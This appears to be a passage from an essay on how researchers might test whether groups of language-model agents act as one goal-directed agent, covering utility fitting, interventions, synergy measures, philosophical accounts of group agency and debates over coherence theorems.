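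If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always turns left scores zero for cheese, because it reaches the cheese only by luck. A utility function fitted to its turns alone would show a perfectly consistent preference for left.

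The definition allows several decisions at once, and mathematically these can belong to different members of a group. But the score would not distinguish a team from a collection of independent individuals. If ten mice in ten separate corridors each run to their own cheese, treating them as one agent that wants as much cheese as possible gives a score of 6.9, ten times that of one mouse. The measure also requires researchers to run different policies in the same environment, which is easy in a small simulated world but hard with a working team, and it describes behaviour only under the conditions observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones, since only the true ones should keep predicting behaviour well when conditions change, but they leave this to future work.

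Groups are also harder to analyze when their members react to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, put two mice in the same grid, where each can see how the other moves. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, an observer must work out what each mouse believes about the other, and this calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The pollution game avoids this problem because its equilibrium has a simple formula. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures can't be objective and that they describe only how well a formal model fits a system. Jørgensen and colleagues can largely accept this conclusion, since they define agency by predictive success.

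Another problem is that a system may fail at a task because it lacks ability, not because it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this with

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

The achievable result is what the model would get if it fully used the abilities it shows on separate parts of the task. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The models, all from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks.

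Everitt and colleagues tested only single models, but the formula works for groups too. It can be applied, for example, to Anthropic's groups of four, in which each member held only some of the decisive facts. If the achievable result is to be right every time and a random choice is right half the time, the groups of Claude Mythos 5 score about 0.7 and the other models' groups score between −0.66 and −0.28. The low scores reflect lost facts rather than a different aim, so the achievable result for a group has to account for how well its members pass on information. Researchers would need a separate task to measure that.

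In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened on the environment to separate an agent's end from its means. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first, so those runs could not show whether it was drawn to the key even when it had no use for it. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

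The same design would suit a team of coding agents. If the team writes tests because the client requires them, researchers could drop the requirement and see whether the team still writes them. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes that recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. A team of separate instances has no common activations to probe, though its shared notes might contain similar information.

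### Information that no single member carries

Another line of work looks for signs that a group is more than a set of independent members, without assuming a utility function. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten agents play a guessing game. Each names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 247 and all ten agents always guess the same number, the total moves between 240 and 250 without ever reaching 247, so the agents have to behave differently from one another to succeed.

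Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several members provide only in combination. Suppose the next total will be too high exactly when two agents have just moved in the same direction. Either agent's move alone tells an observer nothing about the next total, but the two moves together settle it. One of the measures is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)],

where V is the group's current error, V′ is its error in the next round, X₁ to X₁₀ are the members' current guesses, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A positive S means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the members' separate contributions do. The measure can miss synergy, because information that all ten members share is subtracted ten times.

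The main experiment compared three prompts, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

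By this measure, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups showed significant synergy at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling all 600 groups, whose scores tended to be slightly higher than those from shuffled data. With so many groups, this small difference was highly significant. The measure may therefore be useful for comparing prompts, but researchers could hardly use it to determine whether a particular team is integrated.

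By a second measure, computed on pairs of agents, synergy was significant in 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the third prompt. But the ranking of the prompts depends on the corrections. Riedl repeated the analysis with the guesses sorted into three categories instead of two. Synergy was significant for the plain and persona prompts, but not for the third, when a steady trend over time was removed. It was significant only for the third when the behaviour of simulated agents that follow a fixed binary search was removed.

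Three agents' guesses together helped to predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. But the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so Riedl attributes the effect to agents aligning with the same group feedback, not to a more complex pattern among them. Agents also differed more consistently from one another with this prompt than with the others.

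None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Of four other models, only Llama 3.1 70B had its highest success rate with the third prompt, at 61 per cent against 59 with personas and 53 with the plain prompt. Synergy predicted success only in groups that also had a lot of overlapping information, which fits the idea that a team needs both different contributions and a common direction.

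Synergy is not evidence of a goal. Riedl notes that it can arise in very simple systems, and in this game the goal came from the prompt. Good results on tests of collective intelligence are not evidence of a goal either, because a group could solve problems well without having a goal as a group. *Superminds Test* (2026), for example, plants tasks in a live social network of AI agents, from logic puzzles to counting in sequence, and measures how the agents respond.

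### Which groups the tests can tell apart

A single utility function could closely fit the choices of each group in the table. The other columns give the likely results of the two kinds of test.

| Group | Changing preferences or payoffs | Looking for synergy |
|---|---|---|
| A lead writes every reply and ignores the helpers | Only changes to the lead's preferences matter | None between members |
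| A random member answers, with a 60–40 split | Averages shift, but single answers stay unpredictable | None |
| Two copies are stuck on the worse of two shared options | They stay there even if the better option improves | None, because their choices never vary |
| Members vote for the middle point on a scale | The group's choice shifts much as one agent's would | Possible, since the middle depends on all the votes |

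Interventions distinguish between these groups better than synergy does, because they show whose preferences matter and how the group responds to a change. Measures of goal-directedness would add the most information in the third case, where the pair gets 1 point although it could get 2.

The hardest case is the hypothetical group that preferred an athlete's record to a new species, although every member preferred the new species when asked alone. Researchers could instruct the members to care much less about the record, confirm the change by questioning each alone, and then give the group the choice again. If the group picks the record however little its members value it, the cause may be a fixed part of the procedure, such as the prompt or the speaking order. To test whether the group treats the record as an aim, researchers could offer it new ways to help bring the record about, such as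 paying for the athlete's training, and see whether it takes them.

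## What a good fit says about unified agency

A utility function may predict a group's choices very well, including choices not used to fit it. Whether this makes the group one agent depends on what an agent is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that being predictable in this way is all there is to agency. Others require something more, such as inner states that cause the choices, or an organisation that lets the group form and correct views of its own.

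### Agency as predictability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: apply the laws of physics, reason from what it is designed to do, or treat it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance. As List recounts in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. This position is called interpretivism.

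For an interpretivist, a good fit counts directly in favour of agency. With 500 outcomes, a Thurstonian model uses about 1,000 numbers to predict choices on 124,750 pairs. If the predictions are also accurate on pairs left out of the fitting, the model captures a real regularity in the choices with far fewer numbers than there are pairs.

But "usefully" implies a comparison with other descriptions. We can also predict the choices of a panel of seven copies of one model by treating it as one model that answers seven times and counting the answers. This description needs the same 1,000 numbers, and it also predicts how decisive a panel of nine would be, so treating the panel as an agent adds nothing. For seven different models, the comparison is closer. Describing every member takes about 7,000 numbers, so a single function for the panel is shorter, but only the longer description predicts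 what happens when a member leaves. An interpretivist could reasonably use either, depending on the question.

"Voluminously" is harder to satisfy, because the 124,750 predictions all concern which of two letters the group will give. Firms and states seem to satisfy it better, since social scientists explain many kinds of behaviour, from business decisions to Cold War strategy, by assuming that firms and states are agents. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested utility maximiser better than any human does. The utilities fitted to single language models have so far predicted a narrower range of behaviour, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

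### Utilities as causes of choice

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states that cause choices. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists detect only by the traces they leave. Behaviourism, the rival view, treats preferences as a convenient way to summarise choices. A behaviourist who has a perfect fit therefore has nothing more to learn about the chooser's preferences, while a mentalist has at most some evidence of the mental states behind the choices.

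An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows why a clue may mislead. At home, a person prefers larger apples. At a dinner party, the same person is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and politely takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the person takes the small one.

Suppose the guest likes larger apples but never takes the largest one on the plate. If a researcher offers three apples only in pairs, the guest will take the smaller apple from each pair. A utility function will fit these choices perfectly and predict every held-out pair, but it will rank small apples above large ones, the reverse of the guest's taste. It will also wrongly predict that the guest will take the smallest apple when all three are available. Offering more pairs at the same party would not expose the mistake.

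Dietrich and List point out that several explanations fit the guest's choices, including a norm of politeness and a wish for approval. They recommend looking for other evidence that could distinguish between them, such as choices in new situations, what the guest says, or psychological data. They also cite the decision theorist Wakker's distinction between models that match only behaviour and those that also match the processes behind it. A Thurstonian fit is a model of the first type until researchers find something in the chooser that corresponds to the utilities.

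In a single language model, a preference might be a pattern of activations, and the probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained are a first step towards finding it. Where to look in a group is less obvious. Dietrich and List identify preferences by their role in motivating action, and they reject the idea that economics should replace preferences with brain processes. So a group's preference could exist outside any one member's head, for example in a written plan that members consult when deciding what to do next. Researchers could test this by editing the plan and checking whether the group's work follows the new version.

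By this standard, a panel that takes a new vote on each question has no preference of its own, but one that stores its members' ballots and answers every question from the Borda totals arguably does, because the totals cause its choices. The preference is very minimal, though, if the totals affect only the answers to a questionnaire.

*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* rejects the sharp contrast between mentalism and behaviourism, arguing that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, then claims about mental states reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs. Dietrich and List leave room to avoid this conclusion by treating the role as a sign of a mental state, which may involve more than that role, but they then need to explain what more it involves. If the objection succeeds, mentalists and interpretivists differ mainly over how wide a range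 of situations to test. Both would still want evidence beyond forced choices.

### Groups with beliefs and aims of their own

List, building on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, gives three conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three. Organised groups and AI systems can meet them too. List regards predictability as good evidence that a system meets the conditions, but not as agency itself.

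A fitted utility function describes at most what a group wants, not what the group believes or whether it can act on its aims. The team of a thousand agents that Martin describes may therefore have a better claim to agency than a voting panel whose choices fit a utility function perfectly, although nobody has fitted one to the team's choices. The team's database recorded what it had proved, its prompt supplied a goal, and its agents acted on both. People chose the goal, but List argues that an AI system can be an agent distinct from its designers, much as an adult is distinct from the parents who shaped them.

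Groups have particular trouble keeping their beliefs consistent. Suppose three model instances must decide whether to release a program. They all accept that they should release it if it works and is secure, and otherwise hold it back.

| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

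Each member's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The group holds that the program works, that it is secure, and that it should stay unreleased, which contradicts a rule all three members accept. If each member flipped a coin for each of the first two questions and then applied the rule, the contradiction would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent.

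The panel always chooses to hold the program back rather than release it, and a utility function fits that choice perfectly. The contradiction appears only when researchers also ask about the reasons.

The group could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and applying the rule to the results. It would then release the program, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the release, but then it would have no collective view about whether the program works.

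Voting on reasons can even lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose the program must also be legal, and each member doubts a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the group releases a program that all three members would hold back. List concludes that members' attitudes can determine the group's attitudes even when the group's view on a question doesn't depend only on the members' views on that question.

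The invented group that preferred an athlete's record to a new species, although every member preferred the species, could have reached its preference in this way. Utilities fitted to the members' choices would not predict the group's preference, but the members' answers about the reasons would. List's account allows such a preference to belong to the group, even though the members' judgements and the voting procedure would fully explain it.

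According to List, a group agent must meet standards of rationality as a whole to function well, and must revise its beliefs as new information arrives. Researchers could test this by showing a group its own conflicting verdicts and asking it to resolve them. Members may repeat their votes if voting is all they can do, but discussion may help them notice which judgement has to change. If the group then relied on the corrected judgement in later decisions, this would be evidence of agency that fitting a utility function could not provide.

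Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, list four preconditions for agency: observers must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings, it must remain the same agent both during a session and from one session to the next, and its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another. They argue that agents built on language models struggle to meet them because the underlying model keeps no memory between queries, its answers vary by chance, and small changes to a prompt's wording can alter them.

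These doubts apply less to a team with lasting records. Perrier and Bennett note that corporations, which have no bodies, owe their identity to stable practices such as the law. Fixed roles and a shared database might likewise give a team of models an identity, even if its members change. Meeting the preconditions would still not make the team an agent, since Perrier and Bennett consider them necessary but not sufficient.

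### A utility function for anything

All these positions face the triviality objection that, for any behaviour, some utility function fits it. The simplest case is the constant function that Jørgensen and colleagues describe. In a less obvious case, the utilities differ but may depend on anything, including the question asked.

If a panel picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no utilities for the three outcomes fit its choices. But a researcher could split A into two outcomes, "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C", and split B and C in the same way. Each of the six new outcomes appears in only one question, so whatever the panel answers, some set of utilities will match. Splitting 500 outcomes this way creates 249,500 new ones for only 124,750 questions. The fit is perfect, but it doesn't help predict the panel's answer to a new question.

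The remedy is to set the list of outcomes in advance and test the utilities on new choices. The claim that a utility function fits a group's choices then rules out some patterns of answers, and a larger share of them as the list grows. With three outcomes and a firm choice between each pair, six of the eight possible patterns match some ranking. With ten outcomes, only about one pattern in 9.7 million does.

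Restricting the outcomes can make a sensible chooser look incoherent. The dinner guest's choices across plates of two and three apples fit no ranking of apples by size, but Dietrich and List think it would be a bad explanation to call the guest irrational. Adding one feature to the outcomes, whether the apple is the largest on the plate, restores the fit. This is legitimate if the same feature also predicts the guest's choices among slices of cake. If researchers add a new feature for every exception, they can again fit any set of choices.

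Jørgensen and colleagues add a different safeguard. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes anything that never adapts, but still admits a player that changes its policy arbitrarily, because a constant utility function makes every policy a best response. The safeguard therefore works only alongside some limit on the utility function.

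### Do coherence theorems imply goals?

Decision theorists have proved many theorems showing that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they maximise some objective. Afriat's theorem about household purchases is one example. AI safety researchers often call these results coherence theorems, and they disagree about whether the theorems give a reason to expect capable AI systems to pursue goals.

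The argument that a good fit is evidence of unified agency starts from exploitation. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap it likes. Starting with C, it pays a cent for B, another for A and a third to get C back. It is now three cents poorer with nothing gained, and a trader can repeat this cycle, called a money pump, indefinitely. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chadwick and colleagues which found that incoherent language models can be exploited in this way. If training and competition remove systems that lose resources like this, the remaining systems should behave as if they maximise a utility function. On this argument, such systems will pursue what they value from one situation to the next.

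The last step is the weakest. A machine that answers "A" to every question perfectly maximises a utility function that counts only how often it answers "A", even though a trader could take all its money by making option A a bad trade every time. Losing money is a failure only if the machine values money, which the theorem doesn't establish. The machine also doesn't seem goal-directed in the sense that worries safety researchers.

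The claim that avoiding exploitation requires a utility function is also open to challenge, because a chooser can avoid money pumps without ranking everything. Suppose someone who can't rank medicine against music gives up a medical post for a musical one, then swaps back to the medical post at a lower salary. They can prevent this loss by refusing any offer that is worse than something they have already given up, without having to decide between medicine and music. The pair who shared a pizza in *Why Not Subagents?* likewise had gaps in their preferences but no cycle that anyone could exploit.

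Defenders of the argument can reply that developers train systems to produce results, such as working code, rather than to be coherent about arbitrary things, and that a system that wastes time or money will produce fewer results. This reply is plausible, but its reason to expect goal-directed behaviour comes from the training, not the theorem. The theorem describes only what consistent pursuit of a goal would look like, and doesn't specify the goal. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom while pursuing a terrible objective, and that many utility functions may fit the same finite set of choices.

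How impressive a group's coherence is depends on whether the group could lose money by being inconsistent. A panel that answers hypothetical questions about kayaks and asteroids loses no money if its preferences are cyclic, so pressure on the panel itself can't explain its coherence, which more probably comes from its members' training. A team that managed a budget for months could lose a great deal. If that team stayed coherent while its members disagreed, its coherence would be more impressive, because the team would have had to achieve it as a group.

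### Good fits without one agent

A utility function can fit a group's choices well because the members are copies or had similar training, because one member dominates, or because rounding hides a split between them.

Researchers can check these explanations by removing each suspected cause and fitting again. They could replace some of the copies with models whose utilities clearly differ, give the dominant member's role to another model, and score the fit on choice probabilities instead of only on which option wins. If a utility function still fits the group's choices well and ranks the outcomes the same way, the group's organisation becomes a more likely source of that ranking.

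Without such checks, a good fit should change a researcher's opinion only slightly. Suppose that a utility function fits well for 80 per cent of groups that are one agent and 60 per cent of groups that are not. A researcher who sees a good fit should then raise the probability that the group is one agent from, say, 50 to 57 per cent. The true rates are unknown, but a good fit is weaker evidence of unified agency if ordinary groups often fit well too.

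### Agents that fit badly

By the same figures, a poor fit would lower the probability of agency from 50 to 33 per cent. That probability would still be substantial because an agent can have clear aims and still choose in ways that no simple utility function describes.

A team with a clear aim may fit a utility function poorly because its preferences are incomplete. It may have no view about which of two unrelated outcomes is better, so its answers will be arbitrary if it is forced to choose. Other teams do not try to maximise anything. Dietrich and List see no reason in principle why the best theory of a chooser must involve maximisation, and they mention Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough. A team that ships the first design to meet a client's requirements has a clear aim, but its choice depends on the order in which it considers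 the designs.

Caution about unknown odds can also make a utility function fit poorly when the questions involve gambles. Suppose one box holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A cautious chooser may prefer to bet on the first box whether red or black wins the prize. No single set of probabilities for the second box can explain both choices, because red and black would each need a probability below one half. Andrews notes that the standard axioms forbid this pattern, although some people would want it in a system that faces real uncertainty.

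List points out that organisations can contain deep conflicts and power struggles and still be agents, as long as social scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. A firm whose directors argue about every decision might give cyclic answers to a series of forced choices and still pursue profit steadily for decades.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay written as a conversation with Claude, Jan Kulveit considers systems in which it is useful to treat both the group and its members as agents, such as a company and its departments. Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to identify such cases in practice, but admits to having no satisfactory answer to what separates a real higher-level agent from agents that merely spend time together.

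If agency can exist at several levels, then finding utility functions that fit the members' choices well is no evidence against a group agent, and researchers need to test each level separately. Agents at different levels can also conflict. A company may want its employees to be more loyal than they wish to be, and a higher-level agent may gain agency at the expense of the agents within it.

A reader's review published below Kulveit's essay gives a small example in which the levels differ. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. In the review's model, a choice shows intent if it is the single best choice for some combination of beliefs and utilities. This rule excludes constant utility functions, which make every choice equally good.

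Suppose both players flip coins. A player may want to match the other and believe that the other would respond to a definite choice with the opposite one. Flipping a coin is then the only best choice, because it gives a chance of a match, so each player's flip can show intent. But the two flips produce each of the four possible results with equal probability, and the pair could always do at least as well by choosing its favourite result outright. The pair therefore has no intent, even though each player does. If both choose heads, the pair's joint choice can show intent too.

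Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that describes agents at every level with the same kind of object, much as game theory gave a common language for conflict in war, gambling and board games. Utility functions only partly meet this requirement. Majority voting can turn consistent individual rankings into a cycle, which is not a ranking. Harsanyi's weighted sum produces another utility function, but only if everyone has the same beliefs, and Kulveit wants a theory in which a group can hold different beliefs from its members.
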